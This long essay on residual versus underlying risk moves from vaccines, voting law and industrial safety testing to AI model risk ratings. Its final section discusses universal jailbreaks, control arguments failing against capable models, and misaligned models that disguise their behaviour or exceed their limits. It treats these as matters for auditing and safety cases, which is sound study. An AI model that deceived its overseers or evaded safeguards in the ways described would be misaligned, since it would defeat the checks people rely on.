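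The low numbers of the early 1970s therefore reflected residual risk, and the underlying risk was still there. Even 65,000 cases understates the underlying risk, since three in ten young children were still receiving the vaccine and many older ones had been immune for years. That immunity also delayed the evidence that the risk remained. In 1976, when uptake had already fallen far, doctors reported only about 4,000 cases. A health official who reviewed the register that year could have wrongly concluded that Britain no longer needed the vaccine.

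### Shelby County v. Holder

Sometimes a precaution ends because a court decides that conditions have changed. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. This control, called preclearance, applied to places that had used devices such as literacy tests and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1960s or early 1970s. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the formula that selected those places, and preclearance then stopped almost everywhere.

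The justices disagreed about the legal question of whether Congress had the constitutional power to keep the old formula. They also disagreed about whether the improved figures reflected lower underlying risk or effective controls.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, said that conditions had changed dramatically. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from 6.7% in 1965 to 76.1% in 2004, when it was higher than the rate for white citizens. Federal officials had objected to 14.2% of proposed rule changes in the first decade of preclearance but only 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. Roberts accepted that the Act was largely responsible for the improvement, but held that Congress could not single out places in 2006 based on forty-year-old data.

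Justice Ginsburg replied in her dissent that ending preclearance while it was still working was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet". Registration and turnout were measured with preclearance in place, so high figures could mean either that the underlying risk of discrimination had fallen or that preclearance was controlling it. The falling objection rate is also ambiguous, because local officials may have lost interest in discriminatory rules or may have stopped submitting rules that they expected federal officials to reject.

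Ginsburg therefore looked for evidence that the underlying risk of discrimination remained. Federal officials had blocked more than 700 changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006. These are like the entries in a safety valve's log that show when it was needed and worked. The objection rate had fallen partly because places submitted many more changes, and the number of objections had not fallen in the same way. She also cited a comparison with the rest of the country, based on suits that voters anywhere could bring against discriminatory rules under another part of the Voting Rights Act. The places under preclearance had less than a quarter of the US population but accounted for 56% of the successful published suits since 1982. Preclearance should have reduced the number of discriminatory rules left to sue over, so this comparison probably understates the underlying difference.

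Both opinions could be right about the facts. The danger had very likely shrunk since 1965, and preclearance was still stopping part of what remained. The majority's figures cannot show how much of the improvement would last without preclearance. The dissent's evidence shows that attempts continued, but a blocked rule might have changed few votes if it had taken effect.

### What happened after preclearance ended

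Texas announced that it would enforce a strict voter identification law on the day the Supreme Court decided Shelby County v. Holder, which effectively ended preclearance, the requirement that some states get federal approval before changing their voting rules. A federal court had blocked the law under preclearance the year before. North Carolina passed a broad set of voting restrictions within weeks of the decision, and a federal appeals court later found that legislators had targeted Black voters. These cases show that preclearance had been holding back some restrictions, but not how much those restrictions affected voting.

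Most studies of that effect use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in places that lost preclearance and subtract the change over the same period in places that never had it. The result should be the effect of losing preclearance, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Komisarchik and White used a design of this kind in *Throwing Away the Umbrella* and found that the decision did not lower registration or turnout among Black and Hispanic voters. Research on individual rules has found similar results. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Cantoni and Pons (2021) followed American voters from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws had no significant effect on registration or turnout, either overall or for any racial group.

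Morris and Grange (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for voting rights. They used almost a billion individual voting records to measure the gap between white and nonwhite turnout. The gap had grown nationwide since 2012, but almost twice as fast in places that had lost preclearance as in places with similar populations that had never had it.

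These findings conflict less than they appear to. The turnout gap can widen while minority turnout holds steady if white turnout rises. The Brennan Center's data also run to 2022, and local rule changes accumulate slowly. Campaigns and civil rights groups may also respond to a restrictive rule by working harder to get people to vote. Turnout would then stay level even though voting had become harder and organising voters more expensive.

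The Brennan Center found that between 2016 and 2018, election officials in places that had lost preclearance removed names from the voter rolls at a median rate 40% higher than elsewhere. Many of those names belonged to people who had died or moved, so the figure doesn't measure how many eligible voters lost their registration.

In 1975 Congress extended preclearance to new places, which gives evidence on the effect of adding the control rather than removing it. *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?* (Ang 2019) compared these places with others that stayed outside and found that preclearance raised long-run turnout by 4 to 8 percentage points, mainly among minority voters. The control had clearly worked. However, the gains may not have depended entirely on keeping it in 2013, because people who had acquired the habit of voting may have kept voting without it. The evidence so far supports Ginsburg's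 claim that attempts at discriminatory rules would continue, but it is divided on whether they have reduced voting.

### When a comparison is informative

The evidence on whooping cough is clear largely because whole countries changed their vaccination coverage at different times. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children within Britain in 1972 would have been much less useful, because even an unvaccinated child was fairly safe when most classmates could not pass on the disease. Similarly, an unprepared Italian firm was fairly safe because its suppliers had corrected their software.

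Spillover can make precautions look much less effective than they were, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 computer systems would fail if nobody repaired anything. Most owners repair their systems, and only 10 in 1,000 of those fail. The other owners do nothing, but their suppliers send them corrected software, and 20 in 1,000 of their systems fail. An analyst who compares the two groups will report that repairs halve the risk. But the repair programme as a whole cut the risk to a tenth of its original level for owners who made repairs and to a fifth for those who didn't.

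The analyst's figure is still right for a single owner deciding whether to join the programme, since everyone else's repairs will continue either way. But a government deciding whether to end the programme needs a different baseline, which assumes that no one makes repairs.

Spillover can also exaggerate the value of a precaution. If guards at one warehouse drive burglars to the warehouse next door, an analyst who compares the two will count burglaries that only moved as burglaries prevented. Analysts can reduce either error by comparing larger units that contain most of the spillover, such as whole towns or countries. But there are fewer large units to compare, and they differ in more ways, so the whooping cough study's figure of 10 to 100 times is rough.

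If the analyst cannot use larger units, they can look for unprotected cases that other people's precautions did not reach. For Y2K, these would be organisations that ran software written in-house, had no supplier to correct it and did nothing themselves. Nobody appears to have counted these organisations, but Quiggin's case would be much stronger if they had no more problems in January 2000 than everyone else.

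## Testing whether the controls work and will keep working

Comparing protected places with unprotected ones can show that a type of precaution works, but not that a particular valve will close when needed. A manager who credits a lower score to controls therefore needs direct evidence about those controls.

The Buncefield oil depot in England had controls that did not work. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling one of its tanks with petrol. A gauge displayed the level and triggered alarms, and a separate switch was supposed to shut the pipeline's valves if the tank became too full. The gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. and the switch was inoperable. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. *Buncefield*, the report on the causes by the regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), found that audits had focused on whether the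 depot had a safety system and had not checked whether staff used it or whether it was effective.

### What an auditor asks for

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the error it targets when competent people with the necessary authority use it as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually use it that way. Many registers record only that a control exists on paper, which is a weaker claim than either.

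| Level | What it establishes | What an auditor might ask for at a fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Somebody decided to have the control | The written procedure, the owner's name and the installation date |
| Well designed | The control would stop a spill if it worked as intended | The valve's closing time, the speed at which tanks fill, and a walk through one delivery from start to finish |
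| Shown to operate | The control works in its present condition with the present staff | Dated test results, the equipment's state before and after each test, and a repeat of the test |

Buncefield's switch was recorded as a control but had a design fault. Technicians tested it by moving a lever, and one of the lever's positions disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the working position, but the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After tests they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

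The PCAOB ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective, but it can raise a doubt. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, describes a depot where maintenance tests indicated that the high-level switch worked, but operating staff said it didn't. An auditor who hears that should repeat the test, even if the certificates are in order.

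The standard also requires less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. The severity of a weakness depends on what the control could fail to prevent, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet, so a disabled valve is a serious finding even at a depot that has never had a spill.

### Proof testing

A proof test is meant to reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed until the control was needed. Suppose a valve develops such faults at a rate of 0.02 a year. The usual formula (rate × interval ÷ 2) gives an average unavailability of 1% if the depot tests the valve every year and 10% if it tests every ten years. The exact average for the ten-year interval is 9.4%, and the chance that the valve is broken rises to about 18% just before the test.

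Even a much smaller change in the test schedule can matter. In an example from *Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017), testing a system every two years instead of every year doubles its average failure probability from 0.7% to 1.4%. This lowers the system by one grade on the international scale for safety systems, although the equipment is unchanged.

The calculation requires a reliable fault rate, which can't be estimated from one valve. A valve that passes ten yearly tests in a row could, at the 95% level, still be developing faults at 0.3 a year, which would make it unavailable about 14% of the time. Operators get better estimates by pooling similar equipment. In another of Green and Bell's examples, 750 devices have 14 dangerous failures over ten years in the same conditions, or about 0.002 a year for each device. They note that operators would generally change the rate used in their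 calculations only if the observed rate is worse, which is sensible because a few good years can easily be luck.

The formula is also accurate only if the test finds every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains why tests often fail to do this. Some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, cannot be tested without destroying them. Others cannot be tested normally while the plant is running, or without exposing workers to another hazard. A technician may also check that a valve moves but not that it closes tightly.

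Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the valve's faults, and only an overhaul every ten years finds the rest. The average unavailability is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

or almost twice the figure for a perfect test. If the yearly test finds only half the faults, the average is 5.5%. A register that records "tested annually" would look the same in all three cases, so it should also record what the test covers.

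Testing can disable a control, as at Buncefield. NRC inspectors at American nuclear plants check that staff have returned equipment to its working position after a test. If one test in a hundred leaves a valve disabled until the next, that mistake alone makes the valve unavailable 1% of the time, whether the tests are monthly or yearly. More frequent tests would reduce the time lost to wear but not to this mistake. Someone other than the tester should check the valve's final position.

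Test results are useful only if technicians record the equipment's condition before they work on it. If they free a stuck valve, test it and write "pass", there will be no record that the valve would have failed the day before.

### Adversarial testing

Proof tests suit equipment that wears out. Burglars and smugglers look for whatever the routine test misses, so organisations also hire people to attack their controls, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover government testers had carried banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' records could not have shown these failures, because screeners do not log the items they miss.

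One successful attack proves that a weakness exists and often suggests how to fix it, while a run of failed attacks only puts an upper limit on how weak the control is likely to be. By the rule of three, if 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. That may still be too high, because at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

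The limit also applies only to attacks like those the testers tried. Suppose testers present 300 forged passes at a warehouse gate and the guards reject them all. If one real intruder in ten bribes a guard instead, and half the bribes work, 5% of intruders get in. That is five times the 1% limit, and more will get in once word spreads that bribery works. Testing another 300 forged passes would not reveal the problem. The same limitation applies to tests of an AI model's safeguards.

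Even for forged passes, a count of 300 trials may overstate the evidence. If the testers used ten designs thirty times each, and guards either always or never spot a given design, the test amounts to ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. A test report should therefore list the kinds of attack, how many distinct versions the testers tried, what they were not allowed to do, and how much time and inside knowledge they had. Skilled testers with inside knowledge may succeed more often than ordinary criminals would, so 67 out of 70 is not an estimate of how often smugglers succeed.

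### How controls decay

Passing a test shows that a control worked on the day of the test. The control may become less effective afterwards because people neglect it, come to accept its faults, learn to get around it or take more risks because of it.

Controls are likely to be neglected after a long quiet period, because maintenance costs money every year and its benefit is invisible. The fuel tanks at Buncefield stood inside walls meant to contain spills. Staff had noticed leaks in one of these enclosures, but nobody had repaired them before the explosion. The COMAH Competent Authority found that managers had not treated such faults as near misses, a classification that would have prompted an investigation.

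A site's record can stay clean for a very long time after it starts testing its controls less often. Suppose a depot's tanks overfill once every ten years, and its manager saves money by testing the valve every ten years instead of every year. Expected spills rise more than ninefold, from 0.001 to 0.0094 a year, but that is still only about one spill a century, so the manager will probably retire before one happens.

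People can also get used to a fault they see often. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The designers of the shuttle's booster rockets had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings sealing the joints. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, but they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When damage recurred on later flights, they and their managers gradually accepted a wider range of it. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold, but managers overruled them.

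Vaughan concluded that people at NASA had largely followed the rules while the accepted standard shifted, so a compliance audit would have found little wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to officials' claim that a ring eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The design had allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The 24 earlier missions also gave little reassurance, since 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 12%.

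To detect this kind of drift, an auditor should compare today's limits with the original design and ask what evidence justified each change. The fault log may not help. At the depot IChemE describes, staff had stopped logging recurring faults, and tanks had operated for months without working high-level switches.

Adversaries weaken a control by learning about it. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-takings and assassinations, which the detectors could not prevent. A risk register that covered only hijacking would have shown a success, even if terrorist attacks overall had fallen less or not at all. Attackers may also find a way past the detectors. For controls like these, an old test result probably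 overstates current protection, and the feared event should be defined broadly enough to include the attackers' alternatives.

### People who feel protected

Protection can encourage people to take more risk. The alarms at Buncefield were supposed to be a backup to careful filling, but control-room staff relied on them to know when a tank was full. When the gauge stuck and the alarms didn't sound, nothing alerted the supervisor that the tank was overfilling.

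On flood plains this is called the levee effect. A levee, or flood embankment, makes the land behind it seem safe, so people build there. In *Reversal of the Levee Effect Towards Sustainable Floodplain Management*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) associated levee construction in the United States with a 62% acceleration in development on the flood plain, compared with 29% in the surrounding counties. The county figure matters because authorities often build levees where towns are already growing. Levees may not have caused all of the difference, since a town may build one because it already plans to expand onto the flood plain. They also found that the pattern later reversed, so the effect is not inevitable.

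In a hypothetical town, a levee cuts flooding from once in 20 years to once in 100, and the value of the property behind it then triples. Expected damage falls by 40%, because floods are a fifth as frequent but three times as costly. A risk register would show lower residual risk, but the underlying risk without the levee has tripled, and so has the damage from any flood that gets over it.

Individuals may respond to protection in the same way, which researchers call risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. A trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s gave this idea some support. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took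 bends more sharply.

Other evidence contradicts the strong version, in which people offset all the added safety by taking more risks. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. The reduction was smaller than the government's road safety agency had assumed. *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, 18 of which found no support for the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

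Compensation seems most likely when people notice the protection and gain something by taking more risk. Better brakes let a taxi driver go faster, and a levee makes cheap land usable. A seat belt does nothing for a driver until there is a crash, so compensation seems less likely. An assessor should measure the behaviour that might change, such as driving speed or how full operators let the tanks get, rather than subtract a standard amount for compensation.

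### Who does the testing

The person who owns a risk usually knows the most about its controls, but also has reasons to rate them highly, because a good rating protects their reputation and avoids extra work. The UK government's *Orange Book* therefore describes three lines of responsibility. Managers run the controls, a separate group such as a compliance team monitors them, and internal auditors assess the work of both groups. External auditors and inspectors are separate from all three. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are.

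Who pays the tester also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in this group then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment.

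Independence also means not sharing the owner's mistakes. The same contractor installed and maintained Buncefield's switch, and its misunderstanding about the padlock affected both jobs. This is a common-cause failure, in which one error disables both a control and its test. Even a tester with no financial interest in the result could have made the same mistake if given the same wrong instructions.

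An owner's favourable rating can be weak evidence that a control works. Suppose half of an organisation's controls work well, and owners rate 95% of the good controls as effective, but also 70% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a favourable rating then raises the chance that a control is good from 50% to only 58%. If independent testers pass 90% of good controls and 10% of bad ones, a pass raises it to 90%. An owner's unfavourable rating is much more informative than a favourable one. Only 5% of good controls receive one, compared with 30% of bad ones, so a control rated unfavourably has an 86% chance of being bad. An organisation can estimate its own percentages by retesting a random sample of controls that their owners have already rated.

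### Credit that expires

A register can apply these discounts by limiting how much a control can lower the score without evidence. In the invented scheme below, a depot's tanks overfill once a year and one valve prevents spills. The rating is the five-year likelihood on the UK's national scale.

| Evidence about the valve | Failure probability allowed | Expected spills a year | Likelihood rating |
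|---|---|---|---|
| Exists on paper | 100% | 1 | 5 |
| Independent engineer has approved the design | 50% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Owner has tested it in the past year | 10% | 0.1 | 5 |
| Independent tester has passed it in the past year | 2% | 0.02 | 4 |

The percentages are a policy choice that each organisation has to make for itself. Here, the rating falls when an independent tester passes the valve, not when the valve is installed or the owner gives an assurance that it works. If nobody repeats either test within the year, the allowed failure probability returns to 50% and the rating to 5.

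American nuclear plants follow a rule of this kind. Under the NRC's *Surveillance Requirement (SR) Applicability*, a plant that misses a required test generally counts as not meeting the operating condition that the test supports. Operators may extend the interval between tests by up to 25% to fit their schedule. If they discover a missed test, they have up to 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer, to do it, although the NRC expects them to do it at the first reasonable opportunity. If they have not done it by then, the equipment counts as inoperable.

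The objection to this rule is that a valve does not break on the day its test expires. At a fault rate of 0.02 a year, a valve last tested 15 months ago has only about a 2.5% chance of being broken. The NRC justifies the extra time partly because the test would most likely have found the equipment working. A register should therefore record both the credited figure and the best estimate of the failure probability. Analysts should use the best estimate when splitting a change in risk into its causes, since otherwise a late test would look like a sudden deterioration in the valve. The credited figure sets the official score, so a missed test gets the board's attention.

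Some changes should end the credit for a control before the year is up. The NRC requires equipment to be tested after maintenance before it counts as operable again. The PCAOB tells auditors in its audit standard to consider changes in key staff and in the volume or nature of transactions. For the depot, the equivalents would be a new maintenance contractor or a large increase in deliveries. The discovery of a new method of attack should also end the credit for a control against attackers.

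An unplanned event that calls on the equipment can renew its credit, because the NRC lets such an event count as a test if the equipment's performance meets the same criteria. But equipment that staff know is broken should not keep its credit just because it recently passed a test. If depot operators report that a switch has stopped working, its credit should end that day, even if the certificate has eleven months left.

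## Separating capability from safeguards in an AI model's risk rating

The developers of the most powerful AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish assessments of how dangerous each new model is. A developer may rate a model as low risk because it believes that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model could do the harm but is not disposed to. Each of these claims needs different evidence and can fail for different reasons, so a risk register should record which one a low rating depends on.

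### Three models with the same rating

Consider an invented AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. It has 1,000 opportunities a year to do something harmful that nobody asked for. The basic relation between demands and failures becomes

expected harmful events a year = opportunities × chance the model tries × chance the safeguards fail × chance the attempt works

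If each chance is 10%, the result is one harmful event a year. Each model below has one chance lowered to 0.1%.

| | Limited capability | Strong safeguards | Low propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the model tries | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance the safeguards fail | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance the attempt works | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected events a year | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Without safeguards | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
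| Without safeguards, retrained to try every time | 1 | 100 | 100 |

All three models have the same residual risk. If the safeguards fail completely, the second model causes a hundred times as many events as the other two. The last row covers the case where a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. The thief could remove the safeguards and retrain the model to do harm, and then only limited capability would still offer any protection.

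Low propensity is harder to classify than the other two. When the concern is that a model will act against its users' wishes, low propensity lowers the underlying risk because the safeguards have less to prevent. But when the concern is misuse, a person is attempting the harm, and the model's tendency to refuse is one of the safeguards against it.

### The evidence behind each claim

To show that a model cannot do something, testers have to turn off its safeguards and give it the tools, time and computing power that a determined attacker would. As in other adversarial tests, failure even under these conditions doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, although a single success would prove that it can.

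A claim about safeguards needs support from tests in which skilled people attack them, and from evidence that nobody can steal the model's weights. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in December 2025, describes tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which is a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. By that measure, the safeguards had become about 40 times harder to beat, but the testers still found a way past them in every system they tried.

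Evidence about a model's propensity to do harm has to come from situations where it has the ability and opportunity to do so, and preferably does not detect that it is being tested. How the developer trained the model also matters.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) gave an early statement of these arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper named the three arguments inability, control and trustworthiness, and added a fourth, deference, in which credible AI advisers say that a system is safe. Deference is not an independent argument, because someone still has to show that the advisers are competent and honest.

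Later papers considered how long each argument would last. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first safety cases to rest on inability, because methods for testing capability were relatively well established. The other arguments had no such methods yet, and models would be more dangerous by the time developers needed those arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that control arguments will eventually fail too. They assume that human testers' attacks are at least as good as any the model could devise, which is hard to claim once the model is as capable as human experts. Developers would then have to argue that the model is trustworthy.

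If that is right, a developer could rate ten models in a row as low-risk while the reason for the rating shifted from the best-tested claim to the least-tested one. Automated attacks may delay this shift. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after comparing the system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself. It is also easier to compare a system with people at finding jailbreaks than at anticipating a model's own plans.

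### Google's five steps

Safety cases have since moved from research papers into company procedures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy for Google DeepMind's models, requires one for any model that reaches the policy's most serious thresholds. The framework has five steps and uses the same vocabulary as an ordinary risk register.

The first is risk identification. Google lists four areas in which a model might do severe harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area covering AI research and misalignment (a model acting against human intentions). For each area, staff trace the main routes to severe harm and work out the minimum abilities a model would need, which they call a critical capability level. The weapons and combined areas also have lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant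 but not severe.

Staff next assess inherent risk by comparing the model with the thresholds, which Google defines by the risk "absent mitigation measures". For misuse, they count only the harm added to what would happen without generative AI. Before a new model's first outside release, staff run tests called early warning evaluations and try to include the software tools and computing power that users would add. They also set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, since an updated model could cross a critical level before the next full assessment. Staff fully assess a later version only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for acceptance.

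This step measures what a model can do, not how often anyone would try to use the ability, so Google's "inherent risk" is closer to one factor in the risk than to the frequency of harm without controls. An auditor should also ask whether the testers turned off the model's refusals, because if they did not, the "inherent" figure already includes a safeguard.

In the third step, mitigation, Google divides safeguards into security measures, which protect the model's weights, and deployment measures, such as refusal training, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Google recommends stronger security at higher thresholds, with the strongest for a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost.

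Residual risk assessment then tests the model with its safeguards on. Staff consider how well the safeguards work, how likely someone is to get round them, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have attempted similar misuse. If attempts are rare, the safeguards don't have to be as strong. Each attempt is a demand on the safeguards, but a low count may reflect deterrence or incomplete monitoring. Staff may also consider whether other public models are as capable and less protected, but that comparison concerns marginal risk, not the size of the danger.

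Google's glossary describes residual risk as what remains after all "planned" mitigations "have been implemented". Like Herefordshire Council's definition, this could count a safeguard as reducing risk on the day staff install it. The main text is stricter and calls for evidence that the safeguards hold up under testing.

In the last step, Google decides whether to accept the risk, and the three grounds appear as separate rules. A model that reaches no threshold is acceptable because it should lack the necessary abilities. A model that reaches a misuse threshold is acceptable if safeguards reduce the residual risk enough and the weights are adequately secured. The third rule covers models that Google cannot rule out as a serious threat to human control, given their stealth and situational awareness. Google can accept such a model because of its safeguards, or because it is very unlikely to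 have the propensities that would make it dangerous. An auditor can therefore ask which rule Google used to accept a model.

The first rule, like a rating band, does not distinguish a model just below a threshold from one far below it. Both pass, although slightly better tools around the closer model could push it over the threshold. The alert thresholds reduce this problem only if staff set them far enough below the critical levels.

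### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the same ground

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also starts from capability thresholds. For chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. For misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about capability, propensity and safeguards. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Further claims cover misalignment that Anthropic knows about and misalignment it may have missed. Others cover whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if those claims were wrong.

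Anthropic considers safeguards "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It considers such misalignment very unlikely, based on four arguments that individually support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them this way is justified only if they do not share a flaw, and a model that can disguise its behaviour could undermine several of them at once.

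OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns capability levels, including High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to a closed computing environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. During training, OpenAI relies on sandboxing and not yet on alignment. It tests alignment when a model enters internal use, and it has begun to use safety cases.

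| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tracked and critical levels | CB-1, CB-2 and AI research thresholds; claims about covert capability | Levels including High and Critical |
| Safeguards | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | Added safeguards at thresholds; claims about mitigation | Stronger safeguards at higher levels; confinement, blocking and monitoring |
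| Propensity | Can justify accepting a model at the stealth threshold | Claims about known and unknown misalignment | Alignment tests for internal use |

All three companies can change their own scales. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticises Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons. It now covers only models that could substitute for scarce human expertise, which he calls strictly harder to reach. Anthropic reasons that would-be attackers lack this expertise, but he doubts that it is the only thing holding them back. A "not CB-2" rating therefore means something different after the change. OpenAI has also been changing its scale. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began rewriting its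 framework in August and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power. The extra computing gives OpenAI a reason to reconsider the monitoring whenever a rating falls.

A rating may also describe something other than the model being assessed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In a filing to investors, the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document accompanying the model's release, it judged that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. A register needs separate entries for the model and the company's research programme.

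### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Because the model reached CB-1, Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. An acceptable rating for known weapons therefore depends on those safeguards.

Opus 5.5's rating for novel weapons depends on its limited capability. In Anthropic's tests, it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limit how far the model can replace scarce experts.

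A new jailbreak or a change to the classifiers should prompt a review of the rating for known weapons. The rating for novel weapons should be reviewed when there is a more capable version of the model, better tools around it or a new way of drawing out its abilities. If Anthropic dropped the biological safeguards because no attack had occurred, it would remove the basis for the known-weapons rating but not for the novel-weapons rating.

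Anthropic bases part of the CB-2 judgement on resemblance to Mythos 5.1. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Fable 5. This is sensible for one step, but small differences can add up over several. If each of five models is 10% more capable than the last, the fifth is about 46% more capable than the first, even though nobody found a large difference between consecutive models. Every few models, testers should compare the latest one directly with the threshold.

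In cybersecurity, the risk rating rests on both capability and safeguards. Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card, although Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. When people use Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Users then get the older model's abilities for those tasks, as long as the system that sorts requests recognises them. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak, which is evidence about its safeguards and its testers but not about what the model could do without those safeguards.

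Some tests were run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in normal use. Working as an agent in these tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate. A model that refuses fewer malicious requests needs better safeguards around it to keep residual risk the same.

On propensity, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which tests the model in thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than its recent predecessors to exceed the limits it had been given. Even so, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and has not returned to the "very low" it used for Fable 5's alignment risk in July.

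Outside testers checked only part of this. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had ten business days of access and used five tasks to assess whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The system card calls the external findings consistent with its own conclusion on AI research. That supports the AI research rating but adds no support for the biological and alignment ratings.

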